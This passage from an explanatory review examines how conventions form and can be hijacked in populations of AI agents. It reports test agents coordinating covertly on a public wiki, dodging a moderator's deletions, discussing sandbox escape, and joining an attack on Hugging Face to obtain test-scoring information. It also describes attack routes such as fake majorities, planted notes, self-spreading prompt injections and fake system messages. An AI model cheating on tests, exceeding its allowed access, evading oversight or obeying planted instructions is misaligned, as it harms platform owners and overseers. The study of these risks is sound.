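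Someone who wants to steer such a population has to win over each cluster separately or get the clusters to mix. The share of committed agents in the whole population doesn't reliably predict success, since the same few agents could be a majority in one cluster and absent from the rest. The split also protects the other clusters if a hijacker captures one. Agents on the links between clusters matched their partners less often than other agents because they heard conflicting letters. That might make them good targets for a hijacker, but Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not test this.

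Committed agents that move around can get past the borders. In the simulations by Shymanski and colleagues, which used no language models, even modest movement sharply lowered the share of committed agents needed to tip the population, and it sped up the takeover more than anything else the researchers varied.

Splits can also come from the software that decides who talks to whom. Saab and Abdallah (2026), in *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, ran groups of ten agents on four small models and gave them ten nonsense labels. In each of 200 rounds, the software paired agents according to a rule. One rule paired only agents that had shown similar preferences in the previous round, much as a recommendation system might connect like-minded users. The table covers the runs in which agents remembered three or ten interactions.

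| How the software paired agents | Runs that ended in full agreement |
|---|---|
| Similar agents only, leaving some without a partner | 21 of 126 (17%) |
| The same participants, with random partners | 31 of 126 (25%) |
| The same number of pairs, with random participants and partners | 78 of 126 (62%) |
| Everyone, with the most similar partners available | 0 of 18 |
| Agents from groups with different preferences first, then everyone else | 14 of 18 (78%) |

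Pairing agents by similarity kept those who disagreed apart and left some with no partner for more than a hundred rounds in a row. Even when every agent took part, no group agreed if agents met only similar partners. In the last row, every agent could have a partner in each round, so those groups had more conversations than the randomly paired groups, which may explain part of their lead. Without memory, no group ended in unanimous agreement under any of the rules.

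These results imply that an operator who writes the pairing rule could keep a population divided, or bring it together, without adding a committed agent or changing a prompt.

Even frequent contact between agents on different models did not always produce agreement, however. One group that mixed Qwen with two other small models, Yi and TinyLlama, repeatedly ended with eight agents on one label and two on another. After meeting an agent with a different label, Yi agents switched to it at most 3 per cent of the time, and the others switched to a Yi agent's label at most 5.7 per cent of the time. Groups of only Yi agents agreed in almost every run, so the failure came from mixing the models. This result comes from only three runs per rule, and Minegishi and colleagues' three families of similar-sized models did reach agreement. Still, a committed agent that sways copies of one model may have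 little effect on another model.

Some models reach agreement but do not keep it. Qwen2.5-14B groups agreed at some point in all 72 of the comparable runs and later lost that agreement in every one, though 31 had agreed again by the end. Groups on the 32-billion-parameter version lost agreement in only three. The smaller model gave far more weight to the latest label it had seen. When two past partners had used one label and the most recent had used another, the 14B model favoured the most recent label 92 per cent of the time and the 32B model 25 per cent. Models like the smaller one may be influenced more by the most recent label than by the one most partners have used.

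More mixing doesn't make a group more accurate. Saab and Abdallah also gave groups of six agents 100 difficult MMLU questions. With random partners, groups agreed on the right answer in 14 per cent of runs and on a wrong one in 28 per cent. When only similar agents could meet, groups agreed on the right answer in 8 per cent of runs and on a wrong one in 18 per cent. Individual answers were right about a third of the time in both cases.

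### Do peers move the group, or does the model's own answer?

When a group of agents ends up agreeing, the agents may have influenced one another, or each may have drifted separately towards an answer its model already had. Yang developed a way to tell these two cases apart, using opinions on a scale from 0 to 100.

Yang first measured how much one agent influences another by showing an agent one neighbour's opinion, varying that opinion, and recording how far the agent's answer moved. The slope of the answer against the neighbour's opinion is the coupling gain, γ, which is 0 if the agent ignores its neighbour and 1 if it adopts the neighbour's opinion completely. The measured values ranged from 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so if the neighbour moved by 10 points, Claude would move by 1.5 and DeepSeek by 4.3. A number attributed to nobody had about the same effect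 as a neighbour's opinion, so γ measures how much a model reacts to any number in its prompt.

The second step was the comparison, described in the previous section, of groups that started from different average opinions. The expected final average is

final average = (1 − κ) × starting average + κ × p

Here p is the model's built-in answer, which Yang measured by asking the model on its own, and κ is the weight of that answer. If κ is 0, the agents only average their opinions and the group ends where it started. If κ is 1, the built-in answer alone determines where the group ends.

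When groups of Claude agents discussed whether the Earth is flat, Claude's own view almost completely replaced the opinions they started with. The groups started with an average rating of about 48, and Claude alone rated the claim about 2, so a complete takeover would have lowered the average by 46 points, and it fell by 46.2. On remote work, social media and nuclear power, none of the four models tested moved the average by more than about a point.

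A group that ended at zero might have stopped only because the scale ends there. Yang ruled this out with questions whose answers lie inside the scale, such as how much of the Earth is covered by water, since some groups reached the right answer from both above and below. Results could also vary between facts for the same model. GPT-5.5 and Claude groups always found the share of oxygen in the air or the Earth's water cover, but mostly kept their starting opinion about how much of the body is water.

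The next table compares Yang's results. The pull of a group is how far an agent moved towards several peers who argued in ordinary sentences, and the spread is how far apart six such agents remained after a discussion.

| Model | Pull of one neighbour (γ) | Pull of a group | Final spread | Shift on "vaccines are harmful" | Shift on "the Earth is flat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 | −6.5 | −18.4 |
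| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 | −26.6 | −46.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 | −28.3 | −46.2 |

These figures underlie the reversed ranking that Yang found when testing agents one-on-one. DeepSeek reacts strongly to one neighbour but ignored several who agreed, which could not happen if each neighbour simply added its own pull. Perhaps Claude and GPT-5.5 give little weight to one neighbour and much more to several who agree. Across 15 models, the reversal was weaker and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The evidence linking a group's pull to convergence is stronger, with a correlation of −0.70 between pull and final spread across 16 models.

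Who talked to whom mattered here too. When each agent heard only two others, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended with a spread of about 35, still well below the other models' 64 to 72. Yang's groups had only six to ten members and ran for a few rounds, so these figures may not hold for larger populations.

### How much power does the developer have?

Where the model's built-in answer dominates, the agents' starting opinions hardly matter, and a majority created by someone else will tend not to last. The built-in answer comes from training, so the developer has more power over the outcome than any agent in the group. The developer also influences every group that runs on the model, whereas a committed agent affects only the group it joins.

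More influence between agents can even strengthen the built-in answer. In Yang's model, κ equals η/(1 − γ), where η is how strongly that answer pulls on each agent in each round and γ is how strongly agents influence one another. If η is 0.1, raising γ from 0.4 to 0.8 raises κ from 0.17 to 0.5, because agents pass on opinions that the pull has already shifted. The formula assumes that agents keep being drawn back to their starting opinions. But Claude and GPT-5.5 agents built on their latest opinions, and even a weak pull eventually brings such agents to the built-in answer. A pull of 10 per cent per round would close 88 per cent of the gap between their opinions and that answer in 20 rounds.

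Developers have similar power over arbitrary choices in large groups. In Flint and colleagues' simulations, once a group exceeded a certain size, the winning word depended only on the model and the pair of words. An operator who cannot retrain a model can still change the result by switching models. For example, when the choice was between "her" and "his", Qwen and Llama groups settled on opposite words.

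But developers probably influence most arbitrary conventions by accident, and it is unclear whether they could do so deliberately. None of these studies retrained a model and then checked whether groups of its agents behaved differently. Flint and colleagues suspect that the original training text, later fine-tuning and the wording of the prompt all contribute to the biases, but they could not separate their effects. A developer who adjusted a single agent's preference could also get the opposite result in a group, as the reversal from "straight" to "gay" shows.

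Developers can more easily use a model's influence on purpose when the question is factual, because they already train models to answer such questions correctly. They still have to decide which questions a model should refuse to compromise on, and this is the difficult part. Gemini groups averaged their members' opinions on nuclear power, which left the outcome to the participants, but they also averaged opinions on whether the Earth is flat. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups averaged opinions on nuclear power but rejected the claim that the Earth is flat.

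## What have AI agents done outside the laboratory?

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found places to leave messages for one another, and they developed shared names, wordings and rules there without being asked. The fullest public record comes from a little-known German wiki. What agents wrote on it closely resembled what was already in view when they arrived, so an outsider might have been able to shape their habits by writing on the right page. No researcher tried this, so nobody can tell from the record alone whether it would have worked.

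### Agents on a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language website for programmers whose pages any visitor can edit. According to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*, it had received about 20 edits in the decade before AI agents began writing on it in May 2026.

*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes the OpenAI test that the agents were taking. Each agent was asked a question that required a number from a public statistics website. After answering, it usually had to wait 10 to 90 minutes for a slightly different version of the question, and a full test had five or six of these rounds. When the test ended, the agent's isolated computing environment, or sandbox, disappeared, along with everything the agent had learned. Many agents got the same task at about the same time, so an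 agent on its fourth question could write down its experience to help another still on its second. *More than Independent* (2026) notes that OpenAI had intended its agents to read the internet without writing on it.

According to the timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), agents posted test links on a related wiki on 11 May and started leaving lists of links on DseWiki on 24 May. Activity rose sharply on 16 June, with about 13,000 edits over the following week, and stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July. Four researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, published the record on 4 September. Two of them told Reuters that they had found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by agents.

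The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's is strong. About half the accounts had names that referred to the company, and OpenAI confirmed the incident after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Within days, independent researchers had identified at least 12 more websites that such agents had reached (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*).

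It is still unclear how so many agents with no memory ended up on the same obscure site. Willison suggests they may have learned about it in training, if OpenAI was still training the model during these tests and rewarded agents that had used the wiki. In that case, later agents would have known where to go before reading any messages. Training would partly explain the habit of meeting there, even if the names and wordings developed on the wiki.

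Published counts of the edits range from about 13,700 to 18,000. The public data contain 14,591 saved revisions from four related wikis. De Marzo and colleagues removed three human accounts and all edits without a username, which left 13,661 edits under 3,099 names. Reuters reported more than 15,000 agent edits, while ICTbusiness gives nearly 17,000 identified agent edits and about 18,000 posts. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) also gives 18,000 messages, under 3,700 names. Most likely, the lower figures cover only revisions that the wiki software had kept, while the higher ones include an estimate of the rest. The highest total includes about 600 more names than De Marzo and colleagues' count, so it can't just be a different way of dividing up the same edits.

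De Marzo and colleagues also left out agents that never wrote on a page about a test question, which left 1,201 usernames and 5,929 edits. The largest group they left out spent the evening of 18 June posting links to a government data set. The main results hardly changed when the researchers put the excluded accounts back in. The analysis treats each username as one agent, although an agent could rename itself and several could share a generic name.

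### Which page to write on

The wiki had no table of contents, and the agents did not make one. No link led to 88 per cent of their pages. To find one of these pages, an agent could guess its name or look at the list of recent changes, which shows edits to the whole wiki, newest first.

When agents added to an existing page for the first time, they chose one that appeared in the last 100 edits 89 per cent of the time. They chose pages roughly in proportion to their share of those edits, so a page with 20 of the 100 received about a fifth of the choices.

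A page with many recent edits has usually had many authors too, but a page with many authors may have few recent edits, because old edits drop off the list. Among pages with similar numbers of earlier authors, agents were about eight times as likely to choose one with ten recent edits as one with a single recent edit. The number of authors mattered much less. Agents were about 2.3 times as likely to choose a page with a few authors as one with hardly any, but they were no more likely to choose a page with fifty authors than one with a few.

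De Marzo and colleagues turned this into a simple model in which simulated agents arrive one after another. Whenever an agent needs a new page, it creates one with a probability of 26 per cent, the rate in the record. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that page. Every edit puts the page back at the top of the list, where the next agent is likely to find it, so a few pages become very busy. The table compares the model with the record.

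| Agents that wrote on the page | Share of pages in the record | Share of pages in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 21% | 19% |
| 10 or more | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| 20 or more | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 or more | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Each simulated agent made as many edits and visited as many pages as its real counterpart, which helped the model reproduce the crowding. But the model roughly reproduced it without representing how useful each page was.

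### What to call yourself

The wiki asked every editor for a username. The agents assembled theirs from short pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces, of which only 256 (6 per cent) were new when an agent used them. "Open" appears in 432 names, "AI" in 409 and "Agent" in 295.

Here too, agents seemed to copy a word in proportion to how often it appeared in recent names. If a fifth of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. Older names mattered little. When De Marzo and colleagues predicted a newcomer's name from the last 30 names and the 30 before them, the recent ones had a weight of 0.83 and the older ones 0.19. The names of earlier authors on the newcomer's first page predicted its name better than recent names across the whole wiki did, with weights of 0.64 and 0.37.

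In the model for this choice, each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. It copies each piece from one of the last 30 names with a probability of 93 per cent and otherwise invents a new one. Researchers have used the same kind of model to explain changing fashions in baby names and pottery decorations. The model produces 252 different pieces, and the most popular one appears in 477 names. On the wiki, the figures are 256 and 432. De Marzo and colleagues chose the 7 per cent rate of invention to reproduce those two figures, so this match is limited evidence for the model. The same rate also gives roughly the right frequencies for the other pieces, which is better evidence.

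### How to word a message

The third analysis covers 17 pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a task. If A and B are the two forms, and ρ is the share of A among the examples already on the page, the probability that an agent writes A is

P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

The floor μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A when the page shows only B, and the floor μ_B is the chance that it writes B when the page shows only A. These floors measure the agent's own habits. If both are zero, the agent copies in proportion to what is on the page. If they add up to 1, the page has no influence. If each floor is 0.05 and 80 per cent of the examples on the page are A, the agent writes A 77 per cent of the time.

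The next table shows the results for three kinds of form. The slope is how much an agent's chance of using a form rose as that form's share on the page rose. A slope of 1 would mean that the chance rose in exact proportion to the share.

| Kind of form | Example | Slope | The two floors added together, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki | "task clock" or "scaffold" | 0.94 | 0.09 |
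| Near-synonyms | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
| Typographic habits | "CONFIRMED" or "confirmed" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

Coined names have the lowest floors because an agent is unlikely to write an invented term it has never seen, whereas capital letters and number formats are already part of how a model writes. In De Marzo and colleagues' own data, agents that saw only "confirmed" on a page wrote "CONFIRMED" 14 per cent of the time, so most of them used the form in front of them. This contradicts the researchers' claim that no amount of copying could shift such habits.

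Agents usually followed the page rather than the list of recent changes. In 348 cases, most examples on the page had one form while most of the last 30 examples across the wiki had the other. Agents followed the page in 72 per cent of these cases, give or take about five points. When the page conflicted with an agent's own past usage, the agent followed the page 77 per cent of the time for near-synonyms and about half the time for coined names and typographic habits.

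Each page became consistent while different pages diverged, as expected if agents mostly copy the page they are on. This resembles the local conventions in clustered networks. Two uses of a convention were 19 percentage points more likely to match if they came from the same page than from different pages. A simulation that combined the page model with the formula above gave a gap of 15 points. The paper describes all three of its models as having one free parameter, but the combined model has two floors for each of the 17 conventions, which gave it more freedom to fit the data than the other two.

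### Could the first writer have steered the rest?

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that whoever writes first can steer a population like this one just by writing on a page that the next agents will read, without access to the models, their prompts or the computers that run them. Newly coined terms should be the easiest to plant because almost every use of one is a copy, and agents have little habit of using another form.

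The formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the first five uses on a page all have the same form, and the two floors are equal. That form would still have an average share of 91 per cent after 50 uses if it were a coined name, and 77 per cent if it were a typographic habit. If the agents' habits favoured only the other form, the shares would be 82 per cent for a coined name and 53 per cent for a typographic habit.

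Unlike the majority-following in the earlier experiments, copying in proportion does not exaggerate a majority. The formula is a straight line, which can cross the diagonal only once, so with any floor above zero the population has one resting state and no tipping point. Committed writers would have a gradual effect. If they made up a tenth of all writers and the floors were equal, their form would settle at about 78 per cent for a coined name and 64 per cent for a typographic habit, compared with 50 per cent without them. After they left, its share would drift back slowly, because their old messages would stay on the page. In the study of opinion pairs, by contrast, the agents' conformity preserved the change.

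All this assumes that the agents copied one another, which is hard to establish from observational data. Agents on the same page were mostly working on the same task, often at the same time, and probably running on similar models, so they might have picked the same words without reading each other's messages. For example, "OECD" became a common part of usernames on 20 June. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes economic statistics, was one of the sources for the test questions, so an agent could easily have got the name from its task. De Marzo and colleagues, however, write that nothing distinguished the words that caught on in this way except that somebody had used them first.

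Part of the apparent proportionality in names would also arise without copying, because the analysis pooled eight name pieces, some much more common than others. If every agent independently had a 25 per cent chance of using "Agent" and a 10 per cent chance of using "Scout", then "Agent" would appear in about a quarter of both the last 30 names and the new ones, and "Scout" in about a tenth of both. Such fixed differences can't explain why recent names predicted new ones so much better than slightly older names did, but a change in the tasks could.

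Better evidence of copying comes from agents that switched from a form they had already used to the one on the page. A general similarity between agents doesn't explain that switch. Copying is also the simplest explanation for why three such different choices followed almost the same rule. It probably accounts for much of the pattern, but how much is uncertain.

Nobody logged what the agents read. De Marzo and colleagues worked out what was visible when each agent wrote, but the agent may have read only part of the page or none of it. Such errors tend to flatten a steep curve. An agent that strongly followed the majority of the messages it actually read could therefore appear to copy in proportion, and a population of such agents might have a tipping point after all.

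Being first would not have been enough in any case, because agents found most of their pages among the last 100 edits in the list. At the June peak, with some 13,000 edits in a week, those 100 edits covered little more than an hour on average. A page that nobody edited for longer than that would drop out of that part of the list. Someone trying to steer the agents would have had to return regularly, or write just before a quiet spell so that the message was still near the top when the next group arrived.

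Findings about wording also may not extend to more consequential matters. De Marzo and colleagues say an outsider could plant procedures and claims about the right answer, but they measured only pages, usernames and wording, where an agent loses nothing by copying. An agent that writes "R4" because others do might still check an answer before submitting it.

An experiment could resolve most of these doubts. Researchers could randomly assign fresh agents to versions of the same page that differ only in which term appears first, then see which term prevails. They could repeat the test with a right and a wrong answer instead of two terms. *More than Independent* has built a small simulated version of the wiki, in which copies of a model take the same quiz and each holds some of the answers in private notes.

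### What happened when a moderator deleted the pages?

A human moderator noticed the links and cleaned them up on 2 June, two weeks before the agents' busiest period. On 19 June, agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. According to Willison, they began making backup copies with names starting with "ZZZ", which the moderator would reach last. One agent posted a notice about the deletions, telling other agents which copy to try if the page disappeared.

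The deletions were too slow to break the chain of messages. The median page survived about fifteen days, while a typical agent was active for about two hours. When the agents stopped on 22 June, only 292 of 4,024 pages had been deleted. The agents stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI web addresses had come to the wiki, and the researchers who published the record inferred that OpenAI had shut them down. A moderator who deleted pages within minutes might have had more success, since the agents had no other memory of what earlier agents had written.

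The backup pages also show that copying doesn't explain everything. Some agent had to notice the order of the deletions and work out which names would be safest, and none of the three models allows for this. The others then only needed to copy the idea. A population that mostly copies can therefore adapt to a countermeasure as soon as one member finds a way around it.

### New names in simulated towns

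The wiki is a single case, and its agents had an unusually strong reason to share information. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (Price and Baronchelli, 2026) covers a wider range of settings. It tracks newly coined names in 2,557,395 messages by 44,845 agents or accounts in eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names in every setting, but only a few spread. Adoption was correlated with exposure and was highest near the agent that had coined the name. Shorter names did better in the towns and on the social network.

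Most of the names that spread through a town within hours belonged to tools and proposals. Baronchelli (2026) explains in *Neuralese in plain English* that agents could write new tools and put them to a vote. If a tool won approval, every agent in that town could run it by calling its name. Of the 50 tools agents built this way, 29 were each used by at least eight of their town's ten agents. The names probably spread in large part because the tools were useful, which suggests that attaching a term to something useful may spread it better than repeating it often.

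Agents can also give a familiar phrase a meaning that outsiders would miss. In one town, agents used "clean null" to mean that they had tested a claim properly and found no effect. One of them then made CLEAN_NULL a result code in a grading tool. After that, anyone reading the result had to know the tool's criteria for a proper test to understand it.

The link between exposure and adoption is observational, like the wiki data, so Price and Baronchelli added controlled experiments. Groups of ten agents played a guessing game about six objects with no distinguishing features. Agents running on Qwen gave the objects names such as "red" and "green", although they had no information about colour. In a follow-up with 20 new groups, two agents from the same group used the same word for an object 63 per cent of the time in the last 20 rounds. For agents from different groups, the figure was 16 per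 cent, even after the researchers matched up the objects to make agreement as high as possible. The words were therefore true conventions, since other groups managed with different ones, though agreement within a group was far from complete.

*Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes similar developments in Emergence World, an experiment that followed eight small populations for days or weeks. In one world, "cold hands" became the agents' term for independent reviewers. Agents in another used "the ledger remembers" to warn that someone's past actions would be held against them. Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. But the experimenters ran each world only once, so it is hard to say how often such expressions would appear if the worlds were run again.

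### Moltbook, a social network for agents

Price and Baronchelli studied Moltbook, a social network much like Reddit whose account holders are AI agents. About half of the names that became widely used in the site's first two weeks appeared again in April 2026 or later. Some conventions therefore last well beyond the conversation in which they started, at least where old posts remain readable.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) is the largest study of the site, covering more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. As on human forums, a small number of agents write a large share of the posts, a few posts get most of the attention, and interest in a post fades with time. But the relationship between a post's upvotes and the size of its discussion differs from that among people.

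These similarities are weak evidence of shared conventions. On the wiki, copying recent edits was enough to make a few pages very busy, but many other processes produce similarly uneven activity, including differences in how often each agent posts. People posing as agents could also run some of the accounts. The lasting names are more informative because agents reused something that one of them had made up.

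People often use gossip to punish those who break a group's rules, so studying gossip is one way to look for norms. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) compares Moltbook with PTT, one of Taiwan's largest bulletin boards. Agents talked about absent third parties, and some of this talk concerned norms, as it does among people. But there was less of the back-and-forth in which people work out a shared judgement of someone. This is consistent with the wiki, where agents seemed to pick up one another's habits without doing much to enforce them.

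### The message board behind the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents in another OpenAI test coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. De Marzo and colleagues write that these agents came from the same testing infrastructure as the agents on the wiki, but OpenAI says the two incidents were unrelated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI for six days to investigate. Their findings are in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

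The test was about computer security, and OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. On 8 July, one of them set up a message board, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

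The agents developed rules for working together as well as names. They used words such as "HOLD" and "VETO" to try to pause or block actions that affected shared infrastructure. These words fit the definition of a convention well. For example, "HOLD" works only if other agents treat it as a request to wait, and a different word would have worked as well.

Other conventional terms rested on a mistaken belief. The agents thought the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, so they called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the answer by an illegitimate route. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look at the answer. The agents worked hard to get around this check, though as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put one in place.

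The board also had an agent that organised the others, which the wiki seems to have lacked. A newcomer with the same task as the founder took on this role about ten hours after the board began, and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that it sent about 10 per cent of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it, often through other agents. No person had put it in charge. This is the clearest case so far of deliberate steering within a population outside the laboratory, although the agent mostly directed the others' work, and METR's account doesn't show whether it also decided which words or rules caught on.

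Baronchelli argues that the conventions helped the agents organise the attack once the project was under way, but did not cause it. That seems likely, because agents with impossible tasks already had a common reason to cheat before they shared any vocabulary. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and outside their task, yet joined because it seemed useful to the group. Copying words doesn't explain that decision. It looks more like going along with others under pressure, as in the opinion experiments, though these agents also had something to gain.

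METR's evidence is richer than the wiki data in one important respect. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' private reasoning and actions, so they could often see how an agent reacted to a message. But they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The data also missed a small part of the communication, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

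The wiki and the message board both depended on agents writing to strangers without being told to. Stronger models seem to do this more. In one experiment in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, agents knew they had a message board, but nobody told them to use it or told them anything about other agents. The weakest of four OpenAI models posted nothing, while the other three, from weaker to stronger, averaged about 7, 28 and 35 messages per run.

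## What could a bad actor do, and has anyone done it?

A bad actor could try to hijack a convention by adding committed agents to a population, making an option look more popular than it is, leaving text for agents to find, or getting agents to pass instructions to one another. All of these have worked to some degree in tests. People have tried to manipulate the agents on Moltbook with floods of posts and hidden instructions, but the main studies of manipulation there do not show anyone hijacking a convention.

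| Route | What the attacker does | In tests | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding committed agents | Enrols agents that always promote one option | They have overturned conventions and shifted opinions | Linked accounts have flooded Moltbook, with no known effect on a convention |
| Faking a majority | Makes an option look more popular than it is | Invented peers have led models to wrong answers | Posts have tried to trick agents into upvoting, with unknown effect |
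| Planting text | Leaves messages where agents will read them | A note from a fictitious agent started exchanges, but nobody checked whether it could set a convention | Hidden instructions have appeared on Moltbook, with unknown effect |
| Spreading instructions | Gets agents to pass an instruction on to others | Instructions have copied themselves from agent to agent | Posts have tried to make agents repost material, with unknown effect |

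### Faking a majority

The best-tested way to change a group's convention is to add agents committed to a different one, but the share of the population they must make up ranges from almost none to more than half. An attacker who controls what agents see can invent peers, and so may not need to add any real agents.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, tested how much invented peers could sway a model's answers. They showed 12 models a reference colour and two other colours, and asked which of the two matched it. Two further tasks used the lengths of lines and the number of dots in a box. They kept only pictures that a model always judged correctly when asked alone. They then added to the prompt up to ten wrong answers, presented as coming from other participants.

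Every model became more likely to give the wrong answer, and some gave it almost every time. In similar experiments, people's error rate levels off at 30 to 40 per cent after three or four wrong replies, but most of the models showed little or no levelling off.

Qwen2.5 32B, the model that Bellina and colleagues studied most closely, conformed much less when a fifth of the replies were correct, and hardly at all when half were. It conformed more on harder pictures, even though it had answered them correctly by itself. Across the models, greater confidence in the right answer did not consistently reduce conformity.

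Models also conformed more when the replies supposedly came from scientists, police officers or judges, and less when they supposedly came from children or chatbots. They conformed more to members of their own group, even when only an arbitrary letter defined the group. An attacker would therefore do better to present its agents as human experts or as the target's colleagues than as fellow AI agents.

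These models were fairly small, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, and had to answer with a single letter. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, letting a model reason first halved the rate at which it followed a wrong majority, so the most extreme results may not apply to agents that reason before they answer.

A staged conversation may also steer agents more effectively than a claim about what everyone thinks. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, agents with a private opinion watched a group discussion. The prompt told dissenting agents that the others seemed supportive, but removing that sentence lowered conformity by only about 3 percentage points on average. Removing an instruction to try to fit in lowered it by 14 points. Agents still saw the discussion in both cases, so the test does not show how well the claim would work alone.

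In that study, agents in groups where 80 per cent were privately opposed also underestimated the opposition by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. An attacker would not have to change many minds in such a group, because much of the opposition is already hidden from the other agents.

### Planting text for agents to find

On the German wiki, early writers may have influenced the wording that later agents used, but nobody planted a term there to test this. Eichhorn and colleagues came closer to such a test in *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*. Five copies of a model worked separately on eight hidden mathematical functions each. An agent could try only a limited number of inputs per function before it had to predict the outputs for the rest.

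The researchers put a note signed by a nonexistent "Agent 006" in a shared folder. The note asked other agents to post their data there so they could look for matching functions. The agents' instructions didn't mention the folder or any other agents, but did tell them to explore their whole workspace and read its files.

Only five of the study's 13 models got the note. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra responded most. Their agents wrote messages in all 20 of each model's runs that allowed four or eight inputs per function. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote fewer messages and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely wrote any. GPT-6 Luna never did in 30 runs, although 149 of its 150 agents came across the note. The four models that wrote messages all wrote less when they could try 32 inputs and needed less help.

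No agent tried to communicate when the folder was empty, so the note seems to have started the exchanges. But Eichhorn and colleagues counted messages per run, so their counts don't show how many agents answered the note. Once one agent had written something, the others may have been replying to that agent instead of to Agent 006.

Fable agents described the request in their reasoning as irrelevant to their task or possibly untrustworthy, and others thought that sharing would not improve their own score. The request, an offer to pool data, was harmless and potentially useful, so an agent that accepted it might still refuse a dangerous one. The researchers also did not check whether the note could set a convention.

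An attacker can also plant text for a model to learn from during training. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this "LLM grooming" and think it is already happening. Their example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites. Few people visit these sites, so their main audience is probably the software that collects training text. If this changed a model's leanings, it could affect every population of agents running on that model, including large ones where the model's own bias determines which convention the agents adopt. The article reports no measurement of such an effect.

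Hidden instructions can also spread from agent to agent without a person's help. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), a survey of attacks that hide instructions in text a model reads, describes tests in which this happened. Each agent obeys the instruction rather than following the others, so the spread alone does not create a convention. But an agent that keeps obeying the instruction would act like a committed agent, so an attacker might be able to turn existing members of the population into a committed minority. None of the tipping-point experiments created committed agents this way.

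### What have people tried on Moltbook?

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 228,684 posts from Moltbook's first 17 days. A language model labelled 18 per cent of them harmful. That figure is probably too high, because most of these posts were labelled "manipulative", the category on which human reviewers most often disagreed with the model. The "malicious" category is more reliable, because a security specialist reviewed its 3,378 posts (1.5 per cent of the total). They included attempts to steal access keys, to get agents to install untrusted software, and to make them upvote or repost material.

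On 31 January 2026, two accounts published 7,179 posts, including about 5,000 in a single minute. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both. Some of the posts contained fake system messages designed to make agents upvote posts and follow accounts. The study did not measure whether any agent obeyed.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes an even larger flood that followed on 5 February. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all the comments in the first part of Li's data, and they posted almost all of theirs on that day. When more than one of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests that they were working together.

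Minorities smaller than 32 per cent have overturned conventions in the laboratory. But these four accounts did not push one shared message, and their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so we can learn little from the flood about whether Moltbook has a tipping point.

People also posed as agents. According to Li, a security hole in the site's early days let anyone post as any agent, and about 17,000 people were behind its 1.5 million registered agents. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how often people intervened. The software that most agents used activated them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so irregular posting could mean that a person had stepped in. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 55 per cent scored above 1, which Li classified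 as human influence, and 15 per cent scored below 0.5, which Li classified as autonomy.

The 55 per cent is a rough estimate at best. Suppose an agent posted every four hours, except for one 48-hour gap around the site's shutdown in early February. With ten normal gaps and the long one, it would score about 1.6 and count as human-influenced, unless the analysis left out the long gap. Li also uses the shutdown to check the method, but writes in one passage that human-operated accounts returned first and in another that automatic ones did.

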